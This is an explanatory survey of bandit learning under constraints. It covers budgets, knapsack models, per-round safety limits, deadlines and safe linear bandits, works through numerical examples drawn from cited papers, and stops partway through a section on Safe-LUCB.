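# Bandit Learning Under Constraints That Are Unknown in Advance or Come From Norms

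## What is a bandit problem, and what changes when a constraint is added?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chooses. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines that look alike but pay differently can find the best one only by playing them, and loses money on the poor machines along the way. An early motivation was the medical trial, where the options are treatments and each choice assigns one to a patient. The model now also applies to choosing advertisements, prices, news headlines and network routes.

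Many of these choices come with limits. A seller has a finite stock, a doctor must keep side effects rare, and a company must limit its app's notifications to avoid losing users. The limit may be a number known in advance, or the learner may have to discover it. It may also come from a norm, which is a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Constrained bandit models add such limits to the basic bandit problem.

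### Rounds, arms and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the standard version of the problem, in which a learner has K options, called arms or actions, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the choice served the task. Each arm has its own fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and the learner mostly needs to learn each arm's mean reward. In many applications the learner also sees some information before it chooses, called the context, such as a patient's age or a website visitor's location. It then looks for a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, instead of a single good arm.

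A learner must divide its rounds between exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them, and exploitation, which means playing the arm that looks best. If it always plays the arm with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst arm happens to succeed on its first two trials, the learner's estimate of its success rate rises above the 0.5 assumed for untried arms. Further play moves the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the learner keeps playing the worst arm.

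Regret measures how well a learner handles this. It is the total reward of a comparator, an ideal policy that knows the means from the start, minus the learner's own total. In the basic problem the comparator plays the best arm in every round. If μ* is the best mean and μ(a_t) the mean of the arm played in round t, the regret is

R(T) = μ*·T − Σ μ(a_t).

Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try arms before it can rule them out. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

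To rule arms out, the learner needs to know how far to trust an average. After n pulls of an arm, Slivkins puts an interval around its average reward with radius

r = √(2 ln T / n).

With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true mean lies inside its interval in every round. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pulls, so halving it takes four times as many pulls. With T = 10,000, the radius is 0.43 after 100 pulls, 0.21 after 400 and 0.11 after 1,600. The intervals are wide because they must hold for all arms and all rounds at once.

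The principle of optimism uses these intervals to choose an arm. Its standard form, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), scores each arm by its average reward plus its radius and plays the arm with the highest score. An arm can score high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it. Repeated pulls of a poor arm shrink its radius and lower its score. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best can be chosen only while Δ is at most twice its radius, which allows about 8 ln T / Δ² pulls. If arms A, B and C have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, then over 10,000 rounds UCB1 will almost certainly play B no more than about 820 times and C no more than about 205 times. Its regret stays below roughly 370, compared with the expected total reward of 9,000 from always playing A. For fixed gaps like these, regret grows only logarithmically in T. When the arms' means can be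 arbitrarily close together, the guarantee weakens to the order of √(KT log T). Slivkins proves that no algorithm can beat the order of √(KT) on every instance.

Thompson sampling explores by choosing arms randomly. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, starting from a prior belief and updating it after every pull. In each round it draws one plausible mean for each arm from that arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. If rewards are 0 or 1, updating requires little more than counting successes and failures. The probability of playing an arm therefore equals the probability, given the data, that it is the best one. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. Two are well tested, with means close to 0.6 and 0.4, and the third has few trials and an expected mean of 0.4. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0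 and 0.18, because the second arm has almost no chance of being best, while the third might be. The method dates from 1933 and is the oldest bandit algorithm, but proofs of its performance are recent. According to *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), these guarantees are generally slightly weaker than those for UCB methods, although Thompson sampling often does better in practice.

### A second number for each arm

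A constraint adds a cost to each arm, a number that measures how much the arm uses up or violates some limit. One of the simplest models is in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022). Each pull returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost, and the learner is given the highest mean cost allowed. Cost is kept separate from reward because otherwise a large enough reward could always outweigh a harm.

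Suppose there are three treatments. A helps 90% of patients and gives 80% a bad side effect. B helps 60% and gives 30% the side effect. C is close to a placebo, with 30% of patients recovering anyway and none having the side effect. The mean costs of A, B and C are then 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the limit is 0.4. Which plan is best if the learner already knows all three recovery rates and all three mean costs?

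That depends on what the limit applies to. A cumulative constraint limits the total or average cost over all rounds. B costs only 0.3, so playing it every round leaves 0.1 per round unused. Switching a round from B to A adds 0.5 in cost and 0.3 in reward, so the spare 0.1 allows A to be played in 20% of rounds. The average cost is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, exactly the limit, and the average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. The exchange rate between A and B, 0.6 units of reward per unit of cost, is called the price of the constraint in optimisation theory. This mix of A and B is the best plan; playing A and C half the time each also reaches the limit but earns only 0.60. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) proves that a problem with one cumulative limit always has a best plan that mixes at most two arms, and that one with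 m such limits needs at most m + 1.

A per-round constraint must hold in each round separately. If the expected cost of every arm played must be at most 0.4, A can't be played, however low the costs in other rounds, and the best plan is to play only B, for an expected reward of 0.60.

| Plan | Average reward | Average cost | Rounds with an arm above the limit | Total excess in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
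| A always | 0.90 | 0.80 | 100% | 400 |
| A 20%, B 80% | 0.66 | 0.40 | 20% | 80 |
| A 50%, C 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 200 |
| B always | 0.60 | 0.30 | none | 0 |
| C always | 0.30 | 0.00 | none | 0 |

The mixed plan exceeds the limit in a fifth of its rounds, which is acceptable under a budget but not under a prohibition. If the limit is on spending, going over on Monday and saving for the rest of the week does no harm. But if the limit is meant to protect patients, the 200 people who receive A gain nothing from the gentler treatment of the other 800. Chen and colleagues make the same point about trials that alternate between placebos and harmful doses. In a later dissertation, *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, Chen (2024) therefore assigns aggregate limits to problems such as budget allocation and reserves per-round limits for cases like healthcare and autonomous driving.

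In an intermediate version of the problem, the learner assigns a probability to each arm and draws one at random, and the constraint limits the expected cost of the draw in each round. Pacchiano and colleagues study this version alongside the stricter one, arguing that strict constraints often make the learner too cautious. In the example, the learner may draw A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The expected cost is then 0.4 in every round, which satisfies the constraint, even though A still comes up in about a fifth of rounds. Chen and colleagues object that such a constraint ensures safety only in aggregate. The objection seems right when the rule concerns the act itself. For example, a doctor who gives a banned treatment to one patient in five, chosen at random, still violates the ban. When the rule concerns the risk a person faces before the draw, the lottery more plausibly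 complies.

Even the strict version limits only the mean cost, so B passes with an expected cost of 0.3 although it harms three patients in ten. A rule that no patient may suffer the side effect would leave only C.

### What regret and violation now measure

Adding a constraint also changes the comparator, the policy that regret is measured against. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always plays B has no regret against the best single permitted arm but a regret of 60 against the best mixture. Two papers can therefore both report low regret while using different comparators.

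Regret alone is also no longer enough. A learner that ignores the limit and always plays A earns 0.24 per round more than the best permitted mixture, so its regret is negative. Papers on constrained bandits therefore usually report violation, the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, alongside regret. Chen and colleagues instead combine the two into one number, scoring each round by the larger of the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost. Measured against B, a round of B then counts 0, a round of C counts 0.3, and a round of A counts 0.4, with no credit for its extra reward.

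Another choice is whether rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. In the mixed plan, the 200 rounds of A exceed the limit by 80 in total and the 800 rounds of B fall short of it by 80, so the net violation is zero. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, count only the excess, so rounds of B cannot offset rounds of A. They compute the excess from the lottery the learner uses rather than from the arm the lottery selects. They note that if they used the selected arm, even the best plan's total violation would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. By their measure, a steady 20/80 lottery between A and B has no violation.

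All this assumed that the learner knew each arm's mean reward and cost. When it does not, it can put confidence intervals around costs as it does around rewards. The algorithm in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020), for instance, keeps a separate confidence radius for each arm's reward and for its use of each resource. The learner needs more pulls when an arm's cost is closer to the limit. If T = 10,000 and the observed averages are close to the true means, A's interval excludes the limit after about 115 pulls, because A's mean cost of 0.8 is far from the limit of 0.4. B's interval needs about 1,840 pulls. The learner therefore plays A about 115 times, at a mean cost above the limit, before it can conclude that A exceeds the limit.

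### Four things the learner may not know

The phrase "unknown constraint" covers several kinds of ignorance. A learner may lack

1. the reward of each arm,
2. the cost of each arm,
3. the limit,
4. the knowledge of which costs matter at all.

In most of the bandit literature, an unknown constraint is one where the costs of the actions are unknown. Pacchiano and colleagues, for example, call the set of permitted actions unknown, but their learner is given the threshold and receives a noisy cost reading after every action.

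In a budget problem, the learner doesn't know the first two items but knows the other two. In the version that Slivkins presents, the resources and the budget for each are given as part of the problem. A shopkeeper with 100 items in stock knows that the stock can run out and how much of it there is. The shopkeeper doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price, and so doesn't know how much money a price will bring in or how fast it will empty the shelves, but learns a little about both from each sale.

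An unwritten rule is close to the reverse. Suppose a parent tells a child to play nicely with a younger brother. The child knows which games are fun, so the reward may be the one thing that is not in doubt. The child has to work out whether noise, roughness or taking the best toys counts against a game, how much of each a game involves, and how much is too much. Similarly, a firm whose regulator acts against "misleading" sales talk without defining it sees its sales figures at once but can't measure how misleading its sales talk is. It learns about that from complaints or reprimands, if it gets any.

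In the three-arm example, the learner might get no cost readings, only verdicts from an overseer (anyone who supplies information about what is permitted) who objects to A but accepts B and C. If the relevant cost is the side effect, any limit from 0.3 up to just under 0.8 fits these verdicts. Under a per-round constraint, the learner doesn't need to know the exact limit, because B is the best permitted arm for every limit in that range. Under a cumulative constraint, the best average reward ranges from 0.60 if the limit is 0.3 to nearly 0.90 if it is just under 0.8. Verdicts on single acts can therefore be enough to follow a prohibition over a fixed list of arms while providing very little information about a budget.

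The ambiguity stops being harmless when new arms are added. The earlier verdicts don't determine whether a new arm D, with a cost of 0.5, is permitted. The learner may also be wrong about which cost matters. If the overseer objected to A's price and never thought about side effects, a learner that judges arms by their side effects may accept or reject D for a reason unrelated to the rule. It can also be unclear whether an unwritten rule is a budget or a prohibition. A parent who frowns at the second biscuit may mean that one a day is enough, or that biscuits are not allowed before dinner.

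## How do bandits represent limits stated in advance, such as budgets and deadlines?

When the limits are budgets and deadlines, the learner knows from the start which quantities are limited and how much of each it may use. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced the standard model of this situation. The name refers to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

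### Several budgets and a clock

The learner has K arms and several resources, each with its own budget. Every pull returns a reward and an amount of consumption for each resource, all between 0 and 1. Rewards and consumption vary randomly around fixed averages, and the learner observes them only for the arm it pulled. The process stops once the total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget, and the reward from that last round does not count. For example, a retailer that sells out in March earns nothing for the rest of the season.

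Time is one of the resources, with a budget of T. Each round uses one unit of time, so a deadline is modeled the same way as a spending limit. The model also includes a null arm, which earns nothing and uses only time, so the learner can let a round pass.

For a shopkeeper with limited stock, the arms are prices. A sale at price p earns p and uses up one item and one customer, while a refusal earns nothing and uses up one customer. *Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (Flajolet and Jaillet, 2015) describes an advertiser who bids for space in a series of auctions in which the winner pays the highest competing bid. The arms are possible bids, say from $0.10 to $1, and the two resources are money and auctions. Losing costs no money, but it uses up an auction and doesn't reveal the winning price.

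Budgets make mixtures of arms valuable. Suppose there are five resources with 100 units each, and five arms that each earn 1 per pull and use one unit of a different resource. A learner that sticks to one arm earns 100, and one that rotates through them earns 500. The best possible policy would go further and look at what is left of each resource before every choice. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any efficient algorithm can compute that policy, even from known distributions, so they use a simpler comparator. If x(a) is the number of rounds given to arm a, r(a) its mean reward and c_i(a) its mean use of resource i, the problem is to

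maximise Σ x(a)·r(a), subject to Σ x(a)·c_i(a) ≤ B_i for every resource i, and x(a) ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. It treats averages as certainties and allows an action to be played for a fraction of a round. Its best value is at least the expected reward of any policy, so a learner with low regret against the program also has low regret against the best policy.

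### Where the price comes from

In the three-treatment example, A, B and C have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and mean costs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Let the cost now stand for the use of a scarce drug, with 400 units available for 1,000 patients. Every linear program has a twin, called its dual, which puts a price on each resource. Here the dual needs a price λ for a unit of the drug and a price v for a round. It looks for the lowest total value of the resources, 400λ + 1,000v, at which no treatment earns more than the resources it uses are worth:

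- A: 0.8λ + v ≥ 0.9
- B: 0.3λ + v ≥ 0.6
- C: v ≥ 0.3

The best plan mixes A and B, so the two sides of their conditions are equal. Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.5λ = 0.3, so λ = 0.6 and v = 0.42. The condition for C holds as a strict inequality. The resources are worth 400 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.42 = 660, which equals the total reward of the best mixture, or 0.66 per patient.

Once the learner knows the drug's price, it can compare arms one at a time by subtracting the value of the drug each arm uses from that arm's reward. A is worth 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42, B is worth 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42, and C is worth 0.30. Adding 0.24, the value of the 0.4 units of drug available per patient, to 0.42 gives 0.66 again.

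A wrong price leads to a bad plan. At 0.5, A is worth 0.50 and B only 0.45, so the learner gives everyone A and runs out after 500 patients. At 0.7, A is worth 0.34 and B 0.39, so the learner gives everyone B and ends with 100 units unspent. At the right price, A and B tie, so the price alone doesn't determine what proportion of patients should get each. A learner can find both by adjusting the price as it spends.

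### Learning the price while spending

Badanidiyuru and colleagues do this with an algorithm called PrimalDualBwK. They first rescale the units so that each of the d resources, including time, has the same budget B. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Pull each arm once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
2. For each arm, take an optimistic estimate of its reward (the top of the confidence interval) and of its use of each resource (the bottom of the interval).
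3. Add up the arm's estimated resource use at current prices. This is the arm's bill.
4. Pull the arm with the highest estimated reward per unit of its bill.
5. Multiply the price of each resource by (1 + ε)^ℓ, where ℓ is the estimated amount the arm uses and ε = √(ln d / B).
6. Repeat from step 2 until a resource runs out.

As an example, suppose the averages for the three treatments are already known and consumption isn't random. After rescaling, both budgets are 400, and each round uses 0.4 units of time. At the starting prices, the total price of a round is 1.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C. The algorithm plays B because it gives the most reward per unit of price, 0.86 against 0.75 for the other two. Each round of B uses less drug (0.3) than time (0.4), so the drug's price slowly falls relative to the price of time. After about 137 rounds the ratio is 0.57, and A and B give equal reward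 per unit of price. From then on, one round of A raises the drug's relative price by as much as four rounds of B lower it, so the algorithm plays A in one round out of five, which is the best mixture. It ends with about 652 recoveries instead of 660 because it played only B while the prices were adjusting.

A real learner must also estimate the averages, and its regret is larger. If OPT is the expected reward of the best policy and B the smallest budget, Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

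√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B).

The first term is the usual regret from exploring K arms. The second comes from the budget and equals √(K/B) as a share of OPT. With three arms, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that share is 10% for a budget of 300, 32% for a budget of 30, and 100% for a budget of three, where the bound no longer guarantees any reward.

No algorithm can do much better in general. The proof uses arms that all give a reward of exactly 1 per pull, but one of them uses slightly less of the resource on average. The learner can find that arm only by pulling the others, and each of those pulls uses budget that it can't get back.

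Better rates are possible in easier cases. Flajolet and Jaillet prove that regret can stay logarithmic, as in ordinary bandits with fixed gaps, but with C resources their bound grows with the C-th power of the number of arms, so ten arms and four resources contribute a factor of 10,000. Sankararaman and Slivkins (2020), in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis*, show that the range of easier cases is small. They get logarithmic regret if there is only one resource besides time and the best plan uses a single arm, apart from skipped rounds. If either condition fails, they prove that regret of order √T is unavoidable on a wide range of problems. According to Sankararaman and Slivkins, Flajolet and Jaillet implicitly assumed the second condition. The three-treatment example does not meet that condition, because its best plan mixes A and B.

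### Spend now or save

All these guarantees assume that an arm's averages don't change. In ordinary bandits, a learner can do without this assumption and keep its regret to the order of √(KT) even if an adversary picks the rewards. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) shows with a two-arm example why the assumption is essential when there is a budget.

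Suppose a learner has 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500. One arm does nothing. The other costs 1 per pull and earns 0.5 per pull in the first 500 rounds. In the last 500 rounds, it earns either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the learner can't tell which from the first 500. The learner must therefore decide how much of the budget to spend in the first half without knowing what the arm will earn in the second.

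| Spent in first half | Reward if the arm later pays 0 (comparator: 250) | Reward if it later pays 1 (comparator: 375) | Worse ratio of comparator to learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 375 | 2.00 |
| 400 | 200 | 300 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 1.50 |

Regret is measured against the best fixed mixture of arms. If the arm later gives no reward, the best mixture is to pull it in every round, which uses up the budget by half-time. If the arm later gives a reward of 1, the best mixture is to pull it in half of all rounds, for a total reward of 125 + 250 = 375. However much the learner spends, its regret is at least 62.5 in one of the two cases. With ten times as many rounds and ten times the budget, this lower bound is 625, so average regret per round does not shrink.

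More data would not help, because the missing information is about the future. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) gives a version that doesn't need an adversary. A unit of budget buys 1 unit of reward in the first half and either 0 or 2 in the second, depending on a coin toss. At least half the time, any learner loses at least a third of the reward it could have earned by using the budget optimally in hindsight.

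Researchers therefore measure success by the competitive ratio, the comparator's reward divided by the learner's. In the example, 1.25 is the best ratio the learner can guarantee. Immorlica and colleagues prove that in the worst case over all problems the ratio must grow like log T, and they give an algorithm that achieves this rate. Slivkins explains that the algorithm randomly guesses how much reward a unit of budget is worth, and that its reward is within a constant factor of the comparator's when the guess is close. With m resources, Immorlica and colleagues guaranteed a ratio of order m·log T, and *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) reports that Kesselheim and Singla later improved this to log m·log T.

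Immorlica and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of arms because one alternative is too hard to compete with and the other is too easy. Against the best policy that may switch arms at will, they show that the ratio can be as bad as T/B², which is 100 for a budget of 10 and 10,000 rounds. Against the best single arm, the ratio is of order K, which a learner can achieve by picking one arm at random and never changing it.

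### Budgets that refill

Some budgets can be refilled, as when a warehouse restocks or a battery recharges. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) allows consumption to be negative, so an action can add to a budget and running low doesn't have to end the process. If any budget falls below one unit, the learner plays a "void" action that never drains a budget and may refill it, then resumes other actions once there is enough again.

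In all other rounds, one algorithm (the price-setter) sets a price λ for each resource and another (the action-picker) chooses an action. If ρ is the budget per round, f the reward and c the consumption, the action-picker scores f + λ(ρ − c) and the price-setter scores λ(c − ρ). The price-setter therefore does best with a high price when consumption is above ρ and a low price when it is below. Ordinary learning algorithms adapt too slowly to set the price, because the right price can be high until the last shortage and zero afterwards. Bernasconi and colleagues need an algorithm that does well over every stretch of rounds, not just on average over the whole run.

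If averages are stable, the result is regret of order √T. If an adversary chooses rewards and consumption, the learner still earns a fixed share of what the best unconstrained action would earn. Let β be the least amount that the void action restores per round. The share is

(ρ + β) / (1 + β).

Suppose the learner plays the best action with probability p and the void action otherwise. In the worst case, the best action uses 1 unit, so expected consumption is p − (1 − p)β. Setting this equal to ρ and solving for p gives the formula. With 0.4 units per round, the guaranteed share is 40% if the void action restores nothing and 50% if it restores 0.2 units.

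If the budget is not refilled, the share is ρ, so the competitive ratio is 1/ρ, a constant. This is compatible with the log T result, which covers all budgets, including those that are tiny compared with the number of rounds. When the budget grows in proportion to T, the adversary cannot force the ratio to grow with log T.

### Choosing when there is a context

A learner that sees a context before each choice has a second reason to save its budget, which is that a later context may offer a larger benefit. For example, a doctor may keep a dose for someone who needs it more if today's patient would benefit only slightly. In *An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks*, Agrawal, Devanur and Li (2015) start from a finite list of policies, each of which assigns an arm to every context. They compare the learner with the best mixture of these policies that stays within the budgets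 in expectation.

The algorithm ranks policies by estimated reward minus a penalty for estimated overspending. The penalty is based on the most reward an extra unit of budget could add. Raising every budget by 10% can raise the best total by at most 10%, because otherwise the learner could have done better on the original budgets by following the richer plan and skipping some rounds. An extra unit is therefore worth at most OPT/B. In the drug example that is 660/400 = 1.65 recoveries per unit, well above the true value of 0.6. The algorithm first pulls arms at random to estimate OPT/B, then sets the penalty to at least four times that ratio. This penalty is crude, but it outweighs any reward gained by overspending. The regret is on the order of (OPT/B + 1)·√(KT), times the square root of a logarithm that includes the number of policies, so it stays manageable even with a million policies.

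This requires contexts to arrive at random from a stable population. Many contextual bandit methods work just as well when contexts come in an arbitrary order, but *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (2022) points out that budgets remove this robustness. If the patients who would benefit most might all come in the second half of the year, or not at all, the learner again has to choose between spending and saving.

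### Deadlines

The simplest deadline is a fixed number of rounds of equal length. The learner's choices then don't affect how quickly time runs out, so the deadline influences those choices only by determining how long the other budgets must last and how useful exploration is. Testing a new arm with ten rounds left is rarely worthwhile, because the learner has hardly any time to use what it learns.

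Deadlines matter more when actions take different amounts of time. György and colleagues studied this case in 2007, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues describe that study as perhaps the earliest work on resource use in bandits. *Resourceful Contextual Bandits* (2014) summarises the 2007 set-up: time is the only limited resource, and each action takes a random amount of it that depends on the action and the context. With a single context and plenty of time left, the best arm is the one with the highest average reward per unit of time.

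This rule fails near the deadline. Suppose a repairer is paid only for finished jobs. A short job takes one hour and pays 2. A long job pays 7.5 and takes two or four hours with equal probability, so it earns 2.5 an hour on average. With four hours left, the repairer should start a long job. It is certain to be finished, and half the time it leaves two hours for short jobs, so the expected total is 9.5, against 8 from short jobs alone. With three hours left, the long job has an even chance of earning nothing. Its expected total, including a short job afterwards if there is time, drops to 4.75, while three short jobs earn 6. The average rates are the same in both cases, but near the deadline the best choice depends on the whole distribution of durations.

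A deadline often comes with a budget. Wu, Srikant and colleagues studied this combination in *Algorithms with Logarithmic or Sublinear Regret for Constrained Contextual Bandits* (2015). In the main version of their model, every action except skipping uses one unit of the budget. Their method, adaptive linear programming, divides the remaining budget by the remaining time in each round and solves the planning problem again with that ratio.

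Suppose a clinic has 400 doses for 1,000 patients. Of these patients, 20% are severe cases with an expected benefit of 0.9, 30% are moderate cases with 0.6, and 50% are mild cases with 0.3. The clinic starts with 0.4 doses per patient, so it plans to treat every severe case and two thirds of the moderate ones, which together make up 40% of arrivals. If only 150 doses are left for the last 500 patients, the ratio is 0.3, and the clinic treats every severe case but only a third of the moderate ones. If 275 are left, the ratio is 0.55, and it treats all severe and moderate cases and a tenth of the mild ones. With ten doses and ten patients left, it treats everyone, because a dose has no value after the deadline.

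With only two types of patient, the optimal rule is to treat the type that benefits more while doses last, and to treat the other type only when there are at least as many doses as remaining rounds. Until then, saving a dose loses nothing, because the learner can always use it later on someone who benefits at least as much.

If the clinic keeps its opening plan, chance pushes spending off course by an amount of order √T, and the clinic either runs out of doses early or has some left over. Solving the problem again each round corrects this drift as it happens. Wu and colleagues prove that if the expected rewards are known, re-solving keeps the total loss below a constant however long the horizon. In the clinic example, their formula gives a bound of about 30 units of benefit, whether there are a thousand patients or a million. The exceptions are boundary cases, in which the budget exactly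 covers whole groups, here at 0.2 or 0.5 doses per patient. In these cases, small fluctuations keep switching the plan between treating some of the next group and turning away some of the last group covered, and the bound grows with √T.

When the rewards are unknown, the learner uses optimistic estimates. The method needs only the correct ranking of the groups, not their exact benefits, so the extra regret is logarithmic in T. *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Xu, 2026) extends re-solving to several resources and to rewards that depend linearly on customer and product features. The total regret is at most of order (ln T)³. After each round, Xu's algorithm adjusts the allowance by the overspend divided by the number of rounds left. Overspending by 0.6 units lowers the allowance by 0.001 if 600 rounds remain and by 0.1 if six remain.

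These rates look better than the √T that Sankararaman and Slivkins prove unavoidable for most budget problems, but Wu and colleagues and Xu assume that the learner knows what each action will consume. Sankararaman and Slivkins object that in the problems that motivated the model, consumption is random and tied to reward, as when a shop loses an item from stock only if the customer buys. The assumption suits a clinic that counts doses or a platform that knows its fees, but not a shop testing prices.

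Costs that differ between arms make the best choice depend on the clock even without contexts. Solving the three-treatment problem for each possible state of the drug budget gives this schedule:

| Drug left per remaining patient | Best plan | Price of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | A for everyone | 0 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.8 | A and B mixed | 0.6 |
| Below 0.3 | B and C mixed | 1.0 |

The price of 0.6 thus holds only in some situations. Near the end, it may fall to zero for a clinic that has been thrifty, or rise to one recovery lost elsewhere per unit for a clinic that has been wasteful.

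### A floor under the reward

A limit stated in advance can also be a minimum. A company that replaces a working system with a learning one may accept some experimentation, but only if results never fall far below what the old system would have delivered. Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff and colleagues formalised this in *Conservative Bandits* (2016). One arm represents the old system, called the baseline, and at every point in time the learner's total reward must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned by then. The learner therefore can't fall below this minimum early on and make up the difference later.

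This turns past performance into a budget for exploration. Each round of the baseline earns a little more than the floor requires, and the learner can risk the surplus on an untested arm. If that arm might earn nothing, the learner needs (1 − α)/α rounds of the baseline before it can try the arm once. That is nine rounds if it may lose 10% and 99 rounds if it may lose 1%. The wait shortens as evidence comes in, because the learner can assume that a tested arm earns at least the lower end of its confidence interval. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2022) extends the idea to contextual problems where an existing policy sets the floor and the learner is uncertain about the context itself.

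Like any cumulative constraint, the floor applies only to the total, so a hospital that keeps its recovery rate within 10% of the old rate may still give some patients a much worse treatment.

### Routing requests to language models

A service that answers questions with language models can usually choose among several, and the better ones tend to cost more per request. *Online LLM Selection via Constrained Bandits with Time-Varying Demand* (2026) treats each model as an arm. Some constraints cap total use, as budgets do, and others, called covering constraints, set a minimum total. Reward and consumption in each round are multiplied by the number of requests, which changes from round to round.

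When demand varies, the wrong choice of model can cost more in a busy round than in a quiet one. Suppose a service has $4 to answer 1,000 requests, with 100 arriving in a morning round and 900 in an afternoon round. A strong model answers 90% of requests well at $0.008 each, and a small one answers 60% well at $0.003 each. Using the strong model in the morning and the small one in the afternoon costs $3.50 and gives 630 good answers. The reverse order also uses each model for one round, but it costs $7.50, nearly twice the budget.

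The algorithm, COPAC-UCB, is optimistic in the same way as the earlier methods. It uses the upper end of the confidence interval for reward and for progress towards each minimum, and it uses prices to keep spending in line with the budgets. Its regret guarantee holds with high probability under changing demand, and the proof deals separately with runs in which a budget is used up early. Optimism about the minimums is risky because, while the estimates are rough, the algorithm may be falling short of a requirement that it estimates it is meeting.

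## Can a learner stay within a limit it does not know on every round?

Under a per-round constraint, a learner can't make up for a violation later. In the three-treatment example, the learner needed about 115 pulls of A to establish that A exceeds the limit, and each of those pulls was a violation. To avoid such violations, the learner has to judge an action's cost before taking it, which is possible only if the costs of different actions are related.

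The standard model with this property is the safe linear bandit. An action x is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs in a cocktail, and its mean cost is a weighted sum of them:

cost(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d.

The learner knows the limit b but not the weights a. The reward is also linear, with its own unknown weights. After each round, the learner gets a noisy reading of the reward and, in most versions, of the cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number fixed in advance, every action in the run must have a mean cost of at most b. The learner cannot be certain of staying within the limit, because a series of misleading readings is always possible.

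### A safe place to start

The learner has no readings before the first round, so it needs some prior knowledge to choose a safe first action. Most papers assume a known safe action, such as the treatment already in use. Others assume an upper bound on the weights, which makes every sufficiently small action safe.

Suppose a drug can be given in doses from 0 to 1. The mean side-effect score is *a* times the dose and must not exceed 0.2. The learner knows only that *a* is between 0 and 1, so it can be sure only that doses up to 0.2 are safe. The true value of *a* is 0.4, which makes doses up to 0.5 safe. The table shows how the learner's knowledge grows if it keeps giving a dose of 0.2 and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. It uses intervals of two standard errors, which are narrower than those of real algorithms, and assumes that the estimates are close to the true value.

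| Readings at dose 0.2 | Plausible values of a | Pessimistic set | Optimistic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | doses up to 0.20 | doses up to 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.20 to 0.60 | doses up to 0.33 | doses up to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.30 to 0.50 | doses up to 0.40 | doses up to 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.35 to 0.45 | doses up to 0.44 | doses up to 0.57 |

The pessimistic set contains the doses that respect the limit for every plausible value of a, and the optimistic set contains those that respect it for at least one. As the pessimistic set grows, the learner can move to larger doses, which speed up learning. Doubling the dose doubles the effect but leaves the noise the same size, so one reading at 0.4 gives as much information about a as four at 0.2. With several drugs, the pessimistic set grows fastest in the directions the learner has tried, because readings on one drug give no information about another.

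This growth may never start if the arms are unrelated. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that pulling the safe arm then gives no information about the others, so no algorithm can obey a strict per-round limit and still find a better arm. The learner would have to ask someone about an untested arm instead of trying it.

A safe action with no slack can be equally useless. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives an example in which the limit is zero and the only known safe action is to do nothing. Doing nothing has a constraint value of zero whatever the weights are, so the readings contain only noise and the pessimistic set never gains a second action.

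### Explore first, then choose

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) analysed Safe-LUCB, an early algorithm for this kind of problem. The learner tries to keep a loss low (equivalently, a reward high). It never observes the cost, but the cost depends on the same unknown weights as the loss, through a matrix the learner knows, so it can estimate costs from the losses it observes. One motivating example is a power grid, where customers' unknown responses to prices affect both the operator's expenses and the load on the network.

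Safe-LUCB first plays random actions from a small region that the bound on the weights guarantees to be safe. In every later round, it computes the pessimistic set and plays the action in it with the lowest optimistic loss.

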